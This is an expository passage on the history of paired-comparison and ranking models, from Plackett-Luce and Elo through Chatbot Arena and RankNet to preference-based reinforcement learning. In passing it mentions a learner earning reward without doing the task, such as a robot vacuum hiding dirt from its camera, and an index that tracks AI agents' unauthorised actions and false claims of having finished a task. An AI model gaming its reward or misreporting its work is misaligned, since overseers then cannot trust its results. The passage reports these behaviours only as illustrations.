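| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.027 |

Picking the worst first gives the same probability for every pair as picking the best first, but different probabilities for some full rankings, so we couldn't tell from even a perfect record of paired comparisons which method a judge was using. Comparing all the pairs instead raises the chance that A ranks above B from 0.67 to 0.70, because discarding circular results removes some of the upsets.

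The Plackett-Luce model takes its name from two derivations. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains that the model follows from Luce's axiom and that the statistician Robin Plackett also derived it in 1975. Dansie notes that Bradley and Terry had suggested the formula for three items.

In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), Plackett wanted a series of models between the assumption that all orders of a set of items are equally likely and a table that gives each order its own probability. Four items have 24 possible orders, so the table needs 23 free numbers. In Dansie's account, the first stage for four items is the Plackett-Luce model, with 3 free numbers. The next stage has 11 and lets a choice depend on the one just before it, and the last has all 23.

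Plackett tried the method on voting data, which Dansie identifies as coming from council elections in England and Wales. The later stages might matter there because a voter who ranks one party's candidate first may well rank the same party's other candidate second. In the first stage, the voter's first choice affects the second only by removing a candidate from the list.

*A simple discriminative training method for machine translation with large-scale features* (2019) instead traces the model to betting on horses. Plackett's abstract doesn't mention horses, although racing became one of the model's uses. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the betting crowd is good at judging each horse's chance of winning but bad at judging its chance of finishing third. Some successful bettors therefore treat the money staked on each horse as its strength and use the model to work out the chances for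 the lower places. If the crowd has staked 4, 2 and 1 on A, B and C, then B comes second with probability 0.381 (behind A) + 0.048 (behind C), or about 0.43.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns nearly identical options. Half of a town's commuters take the train and half take a red bus, so the two have equal strengths. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. Nobody cares about the colour, so commuters would also split evenly if their only choice were between the two buses, or between the blue bus and the train.

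All three strengths are now equal, so Luce's formula gives each option 1/3. The buses' combined share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 only because they now come in two colors. More plausibly, the train keeps 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. But then the odds of the train against the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which the axiom rules out.

McFadden's example of this weakness uses two bicycles and a pony. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit the economist Gérard Debreu with identifying the weakness in 1960, and write that experiments have since found systematic violations of Luce's model.

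Each of the three pairs splits evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model fits the paired comparisons perfectly. The problem appears only when someone uses the strengths to predict a choice among all three options.

Replacing extreme-value noise with normal noise doesn't help either, because three options with equal scores and independent noise of the same kind must each win a third of the time by symmetry. The mistake is assuming that the noise is independent. Anything that puts a commuter off the red bus, such as heavy traffic, probably puts the same commuter off the blue one. If the two buses shared all their noise, their scores would rise and fall together, and the train would still be chosen half the time.

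Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, took this approach, using normally distributed noise that can be correlated between options. They called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". The psychologist Amos Tversky had proposed a different solution in 1972, a model in which people eliminate options one feature at a time.

McFadden's group may have run into this problem in practice when it forecast how people in the San Francisco area would travel once the BART rail system opened. In Access Magazine, he recalled that they had overestimated bus use. The model produces this error when a new service resembles the bus more than the car, because in the model the new service takes the same fraction of riders from each. Other mistakes in the forecast could also have caused the overestimate.

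Defenders of the axiom mostly argue that it is convenient. Luce's formula needs one division, while in 1976 McFadden considered correlated normal noise impractical for more than four options. Computers are much better now, but Fang and colleagues still say that researchers often use the assumption, despite the criticism, because it is mathematically tractable. That is a good reason to try the formula first, but it isn't evidence that people choose that way.

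The better defence is that many menus contain no near-copies. If the town had opened a ferry that appealed equally to train and bus passengers, a one-third share for each option might have been about right. In the survey, McFadden himself calls the property inappropriate only "in some applications", namely those where people see two of the options as similar.

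## Elo ratings, from chess players to language models

Zermelo's method needs a complete record of games. Rating a chess federation's members is harder because they play all year and their strength changes. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master in the United States, designed a system that adjusts two players' ratings after a game without going back to earlier results. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and the world federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. Glickman notes that simple arithmetic made the system practical for large numbers of players with changing abilities.

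### How an Elo rating changes

An Elo rating is a score on a different scale. In the version that most organisations now use, player A's expected result against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, so E is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. This is the logistic function with 10 in place of e, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A strength of s corresponds to a rating of 400 × log₁₀(s), plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

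Players with strengths of 4 and 1 are therefore about 241 points apart, and the favourite's expected result is 0.8, as in the Bradley-Terry model. After the game, each rating changes by this rule:

new R = R + K(S − E)

S is the actual result, and K sets the size of the change. With K = 32, the favourite gains 32 × (1 − 0.8) = 6.4 points for a win and loses 32 × 0.8 = 25.6 points for a defeat. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the ratings are right, the favourite wins four games in five, and four gains of 6.4 cancel one loss of 25.6. A favourite who wins more often than that gains rating points until the predictions match the results.

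A large K lets a rating follow an improving player quickly, but it also makes the rating jump after a lucky win. FIDE uses 40 for new players, 20 for most others and 10 for those who have reached 2400. Ratings can still lag behind players' strength. In 2023 the chess statistician Jeff Sonas reported that some lower-rated players were scoring up to 15% better than predicted. FIDE responded in March 2024 by raising every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000.

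### Which curve Elo used

Elo's theory was closer to Thurstone's. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283. The US federation found that weaker players won more often than his theory predicted and switched to the logistic function.

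FIDE kept Elo's table for converting percentages into rating differences. Some descriptions call that table an approximation to the logistic function, but its entries are closer to the normal curve:

| Expected result | FIDE table | Normal curve | Logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 149 | 150 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 240 | 240 | 241 |
| 0.90 | 366 | 366 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 677 | 665 | 798 |

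The normal column uses a standard deviation of 285.7, the rounded value that Elo used for his table. At an expected score of 99%, the two curves are more than 100 rating points apart.

Glickman writes that Elo's system rests on the model in Zermelo's paper, which is true of the logistic version but not of Elo's original table. Elo did not cite Zermelo, but he did refer to Bühlmann and Huber, and to I. J. Good, who had cited Zermelo. At about the same time, György Karoly and Roger Cook independently developed a system on the same principles for the New South Wales Chess Association.

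### One gradient step per game

With the logistic function, Elo's rule is also a standard step in machine learning. For a single game without draws, the slope of the pairwise loss with respect to A's score u_A is −(1 − E) if A wins and E if A loses. Both equal −(S − E). Gradient descent moves the score a small step against the slope:

new u_A = u_A + η(S − E)

The number η is called the learning rate. One unit of u equals 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) rating points, so this is Elo's rule with K ≈ 173.7 × η. A K of 32 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.18. With the normal curve, the match isn't exact because the slope of the loss contains an extra factor that depends on the gap between the players' ratings.

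Arena, the company that now runs the Chatbot Arena website, points out that Elo scores never converge because they move by one fixed-size step per game. This is useful when a competitor's strength is changing, but a drawback when it is fixed. The scores also depend on the order of the games. If two players start with equal ratings and each beats the other once, with K = 32, the winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead, although maximum likelihood would rate them equal.

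### Draws

Elo counted a draw as half a win, as Zermelo had, so an expected result of 0.8 does not determine how often the players draw. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that give draws their own probability.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. With a constant ν of at least 1, their formula is

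P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + ν × s_j)

The formula for j is the same with the strengths exchanged, and a tie takes the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom and treated the tie as a third option, with a strength of ν√(s_i × s_j):

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i × s_j))

The table applies the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to players A and C, whose strengths are 4 and 1. With a constant of 2 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, both models predict that equally strong players draw a third of their games.

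| Model | A wins | Draw | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Kupper | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Davidson | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Two mini-games | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.040 |

Davidson's version keeps the odds of a win against a loss at 4 to 1, while Rao and Kupper's raises them to 6 to 1. The last row shows what happens if we literally treat a draw as half a win. Each game becomes two mini-games, A wins each with probability 0.8, and the game is a draw if each player wins one. Equal players would then draw exactly half their games, regardless of the data.

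### Uncertain ratings: Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo's system stores one number per player, whether that player has finished five games or five thousand. This hides how uncertain the rating is and distorts predictions. A player rated 1900 has an expected result of 76.0% against one rated 1700. If the weaker player's true rating is equally likely to be 1600 or 1800, the expected result falls to 74.5%, the average of the two predictions.

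Glickman's own system, Glicko, adds a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain a rating is. A new player starts with a deviation of 350 points. Games reduce it, and time away from chess increases it. In effect, the deviation gives each player a personal K. The larger an opponent's deviation, the closer the expected result moves to 1/2. If the 241-point favourite loses to an opponent whose rating is certain, the favourite drops about 11 points with a deviation of 50, or about 342 with a newcomer's deviation of 350.

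Glicko is a Bayesian method, meaning it starts with a range of plausible strengths for each player and revises that range using game results. The starting range also keeps ratings finite for players who have won or lost every game.

Microsoft developed TrueSkill in the 2000s for its Xbox Live gaming service, where many matches involve teams. TrueSkill represents each player's skill by an average and an uncertainty. It adds normally distributed noise to each player's skill to get a performance, adds up the performances in each team, and predicts a draw when the totals fall within a set margin. After a match, it updates every player's average and uncertainty, with the largest changes for players whose skills are most uncertain. The normally distributed noise makes TrueSkill similar to the Thurstone model.

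### Chatbot Arena

In 2023 researchers began using the same methods to rank language models. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena that spring. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered about a week of votes and put an open model called Vicuna-13B first, with an Elo rating of 1169.

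Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain, in a paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, that the site asks for comparisons because getting so many visitors to follow one grading standard would be difficult. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

In a December 2023 update to *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS reported that Elo ratings updated after each vote varied considerably, and that it was hard to find a K that kept them stable and still let new models rise quickly. The team first tried putting the votes in 1,000 random orders and running the updates on each. This steadied the ratings but overstated their uncertainty.

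Unlike a chess federation, LMSYS had every vote in one place, and most of the models it rated did not change. It therefore then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once by maximum likelihood. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the confidence intervals became more informative, with wider intervals for new models that had few votes. The site kept a chess-like scale, on which GPT-4-Turbo had 1217 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1112. The 105-point gap corresponds to an expected result of about 65% for GPT-4-Turbo.

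A single fit assumes that each competitor stays the same, so LMSYS stopped combining votes for different versions of a model. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was then rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered that visitors or their requests might have changed over the summer, and that the older version had never been compared with the models added later.

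Chiang and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for the formula and Elo for the ratings that the formula replaced. They allow for the formula being only an approximation. In that case, the best-fitting scores depend on which models met most often, so they give more weight to votes on rarely matched pairs, aiming for the scores that would result if every pair met equally often. They also calculate the confidence intervals with a method that stays valid in large samples even if the formula is wrong. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models whose intervals overlap may share a rank.

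Chatbot Arena's developers also treated a tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli and colleagues tried the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models on the site's votes and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties. Each model has a single constant for ties, but some pairs of chatbots tie more often than you would expect from their scores. When Ameli and colleagues let the constant vary, with each chatbot in a pair contributing to it, the errors on ties fell about a hundredfold.

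### Adjusting for style and position

Visitors may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings. One can estimate such effects together with the scores. In the general form that Fang and colleagues describe, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j + v(x_i − x_j))))

where x is a measurable feature of each answer, such as its length, and v is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose A beats B two-thirds of the time and usually writes longer answers. If the fit shows that the typical difference in length is enough to double the odds, A and B get equal scores. The fit can separate length from quality only because each model's answers vary in length.

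Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting in this way. Its scores estimate which model would win if the answers were alike in these respects. But the adjustment can also remove real merit, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. The effects also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied how style affects votes there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

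Chess statisticians had long added a term to the fit to allow for the advantage of playing white. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

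### The Leaderboard Illusion

Such corrections deal with how people vote, but developers can also influence which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, reported that a handful of developers had privately tested several versions of a model on the site before release and could withdraw scores they did not like. One developer had tested 27 versions. Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, presented the study as its work. It said that some models also appeared in comparisons more often than others, and that both practices encouraged developers to optimise for Arena instead of making real progress.

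The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

Arena's operators replied that they rank only the model a developer releases. The Decoder reports that they also disputed that testing more versions automatically gives an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point. If companies can test dozens of versions and publish only the winner, they have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public never learns how the other versions did.

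In a longer response, Arena argued that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. That is right for the error that comes from luck in the first scores. If a released model's score includes 2,000 votes from private testing, 2,000 new votes halve that error, and 18,000 reduce it to a tenth. But the 27 versions probably also differ in how much Arena's voters like them. A developer who picks the version these voters like best keeps that advantage however many votes come in, and it may not carry over to other users.

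Arena promised to disclose that every provider may test several versions, and to show clearly which models it has retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. Readers can tell from the label that a score is early, but they still cannot see the scores that a developer chose not to publish.

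### Arena in late 2026

The research project is now a large business. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company, then called LMArena, had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It shortened its name to Arena the same month. By June its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Because Arena sells evaluations while running the industry's best-known public ranking, it has more reason than a university project to show that it treats every developer alike.

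Arena's changelog lists separate rankings for text, code, search, documents, images and video. Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it added Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out tasks with tools. The ranking uses signs of success or failure in users' sessions, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to try again. In October Arena released an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

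Measures like these avoid some of the problems of voting, but they depend on someone's definition of success. Agent Arena's original measure of steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the definition in September.

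### Rating a competitor and scoring an answer

Christiano and colleagues compared their reward model to Elo ratings, which use the same formula but score a different kind of item. Arena rates whole language models, each of which had received about 8,000 votes on average by January 2024. A model's score summarises its results over whatever visitors happened to ask, so a model can rank first overall and still lose most comparisons on legal questions.

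In RLHF, the item being rated is one answer to one request. Fang and colleagues use the same notation for leaderboards and reward models. On a leaderboard, each language model has its own number, u_i, which can be adjusted freely during fitting. A reward model uses one function to calculate each answer's number from the text of the request and the answer.

A reward model needs to score all answers with one shared function because many answers appear in only one comparison. If each answer had its own independent score, maximum likelihood would have no finite solution, and Elo's rule, with equal starting ratings, would give every winner the same rating. The shared function lets the model learn from all the comparisons which features tend to go with winning.

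## Search engines and machine learning, 1998 to 2010

A search engine can't rate each web page individually, as a chess federation rates players, because nobody has compared most of the pages, especially for a query a user has just typed. It can instead calculate each page's score from features such as how many of the query's words appear in the title. McFadden had scored travellers' options this way in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers later did the same with neural networks, though they mostly derived the formula in other ways.

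### Combining two-class classifiers

Hastie and Tibshirani (1998), in *Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, used the Bradley-Terry model to sort observations into classes, for example to decide which of the ten digits someone has written. Separating two classes is often easier than separating ten, so one approach is to train a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Each classifier gives the probability that the written digit is one member of its pair, assuming that it is one of the two. The difficulty is combining these 45 probabilities into ten, one for each digit.

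Jerome Friedman had suggested in 1996 choosing the class with the most pairwise wins. Hastie and Tibshirani also wanted to use the size of each win. If class i has probability p_i, its probability against class j is p_i / (p_i + p_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. They cited the 1952 paper for the formula and fitted the probabilities with the same step-by-step procedure.

The classifiers' answers often contradict each other. In one example, class 1 beats class 2 with probability 0.9, class 2 beats class 3 with probability 0.7, and class 3 beats class 1 with probability 0.6. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives the classes probabilities of 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28. Class 1 comes first because it had the most decisive win. The fit also reverses the other two results, with class 1 beating class 3 about 63% of the time and class 3 beating class 2 about 53% of the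 time.

In one simulated problem, this method had an error rate of 35.8%, compared with 44.9% for Friedman's rule. In another, the two error rates were nearly equal (13.6% and 13.2%). In a shorter conference version, Hastie and Tibshirani reported a test with ten classes in which their method nearly halved the error rates of ordinary classifiers. Friedman's rule did almost as well in that test, so most of the gain came from comparing classes in pairs and tuning the classifier for each pair separately.

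Hastie and Tibshirani also proved that when all pairs count equally, the fitted probabilities put the classes in the same order as their average pairwise results. They thought researchers on paired comparisons might already know this result, which is Zermelo's 1928 theorem about balanced tournaments.

In this method, the strengths depend on the observation's features, but the computer has to refit them for every new observation. RankNet replaced this refitting with a single function.

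### How RankNet learns from a pair of documents

Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began working together on search results in 2004, according to Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, a retrospective by Chris Burges. RankNet was the first ranking algorithm they put into use. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which a simpler program first finds up to 1,000 documents for a query. For each document, a neural network takes a list of numbers describing the document and its match with the query, and produces a single output, o. The search engine sorts the documents by o.

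To train the network, the computer takes two documents for the same query, one of which human judges rated higher. It runs both through the same network and applies the logistic function to the difference between the outputs:

P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(o_i − o_j)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the network's outputs as scores. The computer then compares P with a target probability, T, using a loss called cross-entropy:

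loss = −T ln P − (1 − T) ln(1 − P)

When T is 1, the second term disappears and the pairwise loss remains. A target of 1/2 can represent a tie, and other targets between 0 and 1 could represent the share of judges who preferred one document. Burges and colleagues used 1 or 0 in nearly all their experiments. In a test on artificial data, they found that including ties made little difference.

The last step is backpropagation, a method for calculating how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss. For a weight w, the slope is

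slope = −(T − P) × (effect of w on o_i − effect of w on o_j)

The factor T − P is the gap between result and prediction, which is also used in an Elo update. Elo's rule changes only the ratings of the two players, whereas a change in the network's weights can alter the score of every document.

Suppose the network has one weight, w, and one feature, the number of the query's words in a document's title. Document A has two such words, B has one and C has none. If w is 0.693, their scores are 1.386, 0.693 and 0, which correspond to strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A judge now rates B above A, which the model had given a probability of 1/3. The slope is −2/3 × (1 − 2), or 2/3, so with a learning rate of 0.1, w falls to 0.626. A's leads over B and C both shrink. The score of a fourth document with three matching words drops from 2.08 to 1.88, although no judge compared it with anything.

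### The search experiment

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. They described each document with 569 features, many of them counts, from sources such as its text, title and web address. Judges had rated some of the documents from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). The 11,336 training queries produced about 3.5 million pairs of documents.

The researchers measured the first 15 results with NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order and gives more weight to documents near the top. The rival methods in the table learn a target value or rating level for each document instead of learning from pairs.

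| Method | NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet with ten hidden units | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |
| RankNet with a weighted sum | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| Large-margin PRank | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| Linear PRank | 0.412 | 11 min |
| Quadratic PRank | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |

Each result has a margin of error of about 0.01. The hidden units let the network combine features in more complicated ways, but their advantage over a plain weighted sum was not statistically significant. Most of RankNet's lead therefore seems to come from how it was trained. All the scores are low partly because only about 1% of the test documents had ratings, so a good but unrated document could count against a method.

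Burges recalled that RankNet trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while Microsoft's previous system took several days on a cluster of computers.

The pairwise loss ignores where in the list a mistake occurs, which is a drawback for search. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives an example in which 13 pairs are in the wrong order. Moving the top relevant document down three places and another relevant one up five reduces the number to 11, but the user now has to look further for the first useful result. LambdaRank, RankNet's successor, multiplies each pair's slope by the amount that NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places. This improves the top of the list, but the scores are no longer maximum-likelihood estimates under the Bradley-Terry model. LambdaMART, a later version that used decision trees, helped Microsoft win Yahoo's 2010 web-ranking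 contest.

### Was the Bradley-Terry model "overly restrictive"?

Burges and colleagues credited the logistic function to a 1988 paper on neural networks by Baum and Wilczek. They cited Bradley and Terry, along with Hastie and Tibshirani, only to explain why they had not assumed that each item has an underlying probability from which the pairwise probabilities follow. They called that assumption "overly restrictive for our needs".

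Their example was a ranking in which A is certain to beat both B and C, and B is certain to beat C. For A to beat B with probability 1, B's strength has to be zero. But then B can't beat C with probability 1, so no set of strengths gives this ranking.

Neither the Bradley-Terry model nor RankNet can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. RankNet's logistic function reaches 1 only when the difference between two outputs is infinite. Burges and colleagues pointed out that writing each Bradley-Terry strength as a constant times e^o, where o is RankNet's output, makes the two formulas identical. Both can get as close to certainty as one likes. For example, strengths of 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1 give A a 99.9% chance against B, and B the same chance against C.

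Their rule for combining probabilities shows the connection too:

P(A beats C) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) / (1 + 2 × P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) − P(A beats B) − P(B beats C))

If A beats B and B beats C with probability 2/3 each, the formula's numerator is 4/9 and its denominator is 1 + 8/9 − 4/3, or 5/9, so A beats C with probability 4/5. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same answer, because the formula multiplies the odds. It gives 1 when both probabilities are 1, but 0/0 when A always beats B and B always loses to C. In that case A and C are both better than B, but the results don't show which of the two is better.

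A narrower objection does hold. Hastie and Tibshirani's strengths are probabilities that add up to 1. As the ranking becomes certain, the strengths of A, B and C approach 1, 0 and 0, and the difference between B and C disappears. Bradley had noticed the same problem in 1953. With scores, the gap between B and C can keep growing along with the gap between A and B. This is a good reason to calculate with scores, although the model is the same either way.

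Targets of 1 also bring back the problem of infinite estimates, since the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen. A shared function makes this less likely because it usually can't order every pair correctly in a large, noisy set of ratings. Burges and colleagues also kept the version of the network that did best on a separate set of queries, which limits how far training can go.

### Losses over whole lists

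Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that RankNet learns from pairs of documents, although a search engine has to order a whole list. Pairs from the same list are not independent. A query with 1,000 documents can also produce almost 500,000 pairs, compared with at most 45 for a query with ten, so training may favour queries with long lists.

Cao and colleagues' method, ListNet, uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing first place and then filling each later place from the documents that remain. They cited Luce and Plackett directly. A list of n documents has n! possible orders, too many to compare, so ListNet uses only the probability that each document comes first. It calculates one set of these probabilities from the judges' ratings and another from the network's scores, then measures the difference between them with cross-entropy. With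 only two documents, this loss is equivalent to RankNet's. Cao and colleagues reported better results than RankNet and two other pairwise methods on three collections of search data.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed a more direct loss that they called ListMLE, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Plackett-Luce model gives to the correct order. After writing down the formula, they remarked that it "turns out to be a Plackett-Luce model", citing a 1995 textbook by John Marden.

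The two losses differ in how they treat confidence. Suppose judges rate A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, and ListNet uses these ratings as its target scores. All three networks in this table have the right order:

| Network's scores for A, B, C | ListNet loss | ListMLE loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

ListNet's loss is lowest when the gaps between the scores match the gaps between the ratings, and it rises if the score gaps grow wider. Xia and colleagues saw this as a fault, because a network that puts the items in the correct order can still have a high loss if its scores are too far apart. In their test on artificial lists of 15 items, ListMLE put 92% of the lists in exactly the right order. ListNet did so for between 77% and 92% of the lists, depending on how the researchers had converted positions into target scores.

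But ListMLE needs a complete order, and search judges rarely provide one. If they rate 50 documents "not relevant", those documents are tied. Xia and colleagues chose one of the possible orders at random for each query, so the network learned partly from an order that no judge had given. ListMLE still did best on a collection of medical queries, though only some of its advantages were statistically significant. Liu's survey *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (2009) grouped the field's methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise approaches, according to whether they learn from single documents, pairs or lists.

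### The normal curve returns

The conference in Bonn where Microsoft presented RankNet in 2005 also included a paper that used the normal curve. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave each item a score f, calculated from its features, and assumed that normally distributed noise affects both scores in a comparison:

P(i beats j) = Φ((f_i − f_j) / (√2 × σ))

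where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is Case V of the Thurstone model, with a function supplying the average sensations. Chu and Ghahramani described the formula as new, and their references include neither Thurstone nor Bradley and Terry. They seem to have rediscovered it by adding noise to a function, which is also how Thurstone had reasoned.

Their main contribution was to learn the function with a Gaussian process, which starts with a range of possible functions in which items with similar features tend to have similar scores. Comparisons then narrow the range. As in Glicko, each prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty, but the method also works for items that may never have been compared. It made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) on three of five small data sets, which had 100 to 1,000 training pairs each.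 On one of the three, its error rate was 12.1%, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine.

The computing time grows with the cube of the number of different items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as long. Comparing the same items more often barely increases it. RankNet's 384,314 training documents would have been far too many to handle without approximations. The approach is still used for smaller problems, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds on it.

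### Preference learning gets a name

Chu and Ghahramani took their division of the subject from "Preference Learning", a 2005 overview by Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier in a German artificial-intelligence journal. The overview separates ranking items by their features, as RankNet does, from label ranking, which puts a fixed set of labels in order for each new case. For a news story about the Olympics, for example, the best order of labels might be sports, politics, weather. In 2010 Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier edited a book, also called *Preference Learning*, which helped establish the name for the field.

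Early work on label ranking drew mainly on methods for two-class classification. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's 2003 method trained one classifier for each pair of labels and combined their predictions, much as Friedman had done for classes. Cheng, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier instead used a statistical model in *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model* (2010). They argued that minimising errors on separate pairs doesn't necessarily produce the best ranking, and that a probability model makes its assumptions explicit.

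One of their two methods gives each label its own set of weights and scores it by a weighted sum of the case's features. Sports, politics and weather might have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for one story and 1, 2 and 4 for another. Unlike RankNet, this method can't score a label missing from the training data, because it would have no weights. The other method finds the most similar training cases and fits the Plackett-Luce model to their rankings.

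Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on 16 data sets. The weighted-sum method beat an earlier method of the same kind on 14 of them. On 10 of the 16, the Plackett-Luce version of the similar-cases method did worse than a version using the Mallows model, which makes an order less probable the further it is from a central order. But when the researchers deleted 30% or 60% of the labels from the training rankings, the Plackett-Luce version won on 11. The Plackett-Luce formula handles gaps easily because one can leave out the missing labels. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The rankings were also artificial, and the researchers made some of them by sorting the probabilities from a simple classifier, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the model describes people's preferences.

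Cheng and colleagues called the Bradley-Terry model "well-known" but cited none of Bradley, Terry, Luce or Plackett. Like Xia and colleagues, they cited Marden's textbook for statistical models of rankings. For the fitting procedure, they cited a 2004 paper by David Hunter, whose method for paired comparisons is the one Zermelo had used. In *Probability Estimation for Multi-Class Classification Based on Label Ranking*, Cheng and Hüllermeier later applied the Plackett-Luce model to Hastie and Tibshirani's original problem of estimating class probabilities and found it competitive in accuracy and speed.

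## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour, up to 2017

RankNet scored existing documents, whereas a reinforcement learning program uses scores, called rewards, to develop new behaviour. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible, so a mistake in the reward changes what it learns to do.

Usually a programmer writes the rule for the reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why this is difficult. A policy may earn the reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. The reward often has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and it is hard to balance the two. Some outcomes should always be avoided, but standard algorithms can't use an infinite penalty.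 And if a task has several aims, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

In a 2009 study of simulated cancer treatment, the researchers ran into the last two problems. They had to choose four thresholds and eight scores for tumour size, side effects and death, and they gave a patient's death a reward of −60. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues called that number arbitrary and added that the researchers themselves had noticed how strongly such choices influenced the results.

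An expert can instead demonstrate a task, but few people could demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar shape. A person could also score every attempt, but training can take thousands of hours of experience. A reward learned from a limited number of comparisons can score the attempts that nobody watched.

### Learning a policy, a preference relation or a utility function

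Wirth and colleagues divide the methods by what the computer learns from the comparisons. It can learn a policy directly. It can learn a preference relation, which predicts the better of two actions in a given situation. Or it can learn a utility function, which scores any behaviour, and then look for a policy with a high score.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), learned a policy directly. They assumed that an expert has a target policy in mind and compares two short clips that start from the same situation. The expert tends to prefer the clip that is closer to what the target policy would have done. If D_i is the average distance between clip i and the target policy's behaviour, then

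P(i preferred to j) = Φ((D_j − D_i) / σ)

This has the form of the Thurstone model, where the score is the negative of the distance and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's answers. Wilson and colleagues wrote that they borrowed the noise rule from earlier work, and it resembles the one Chu and Ghahramani used in 2005.

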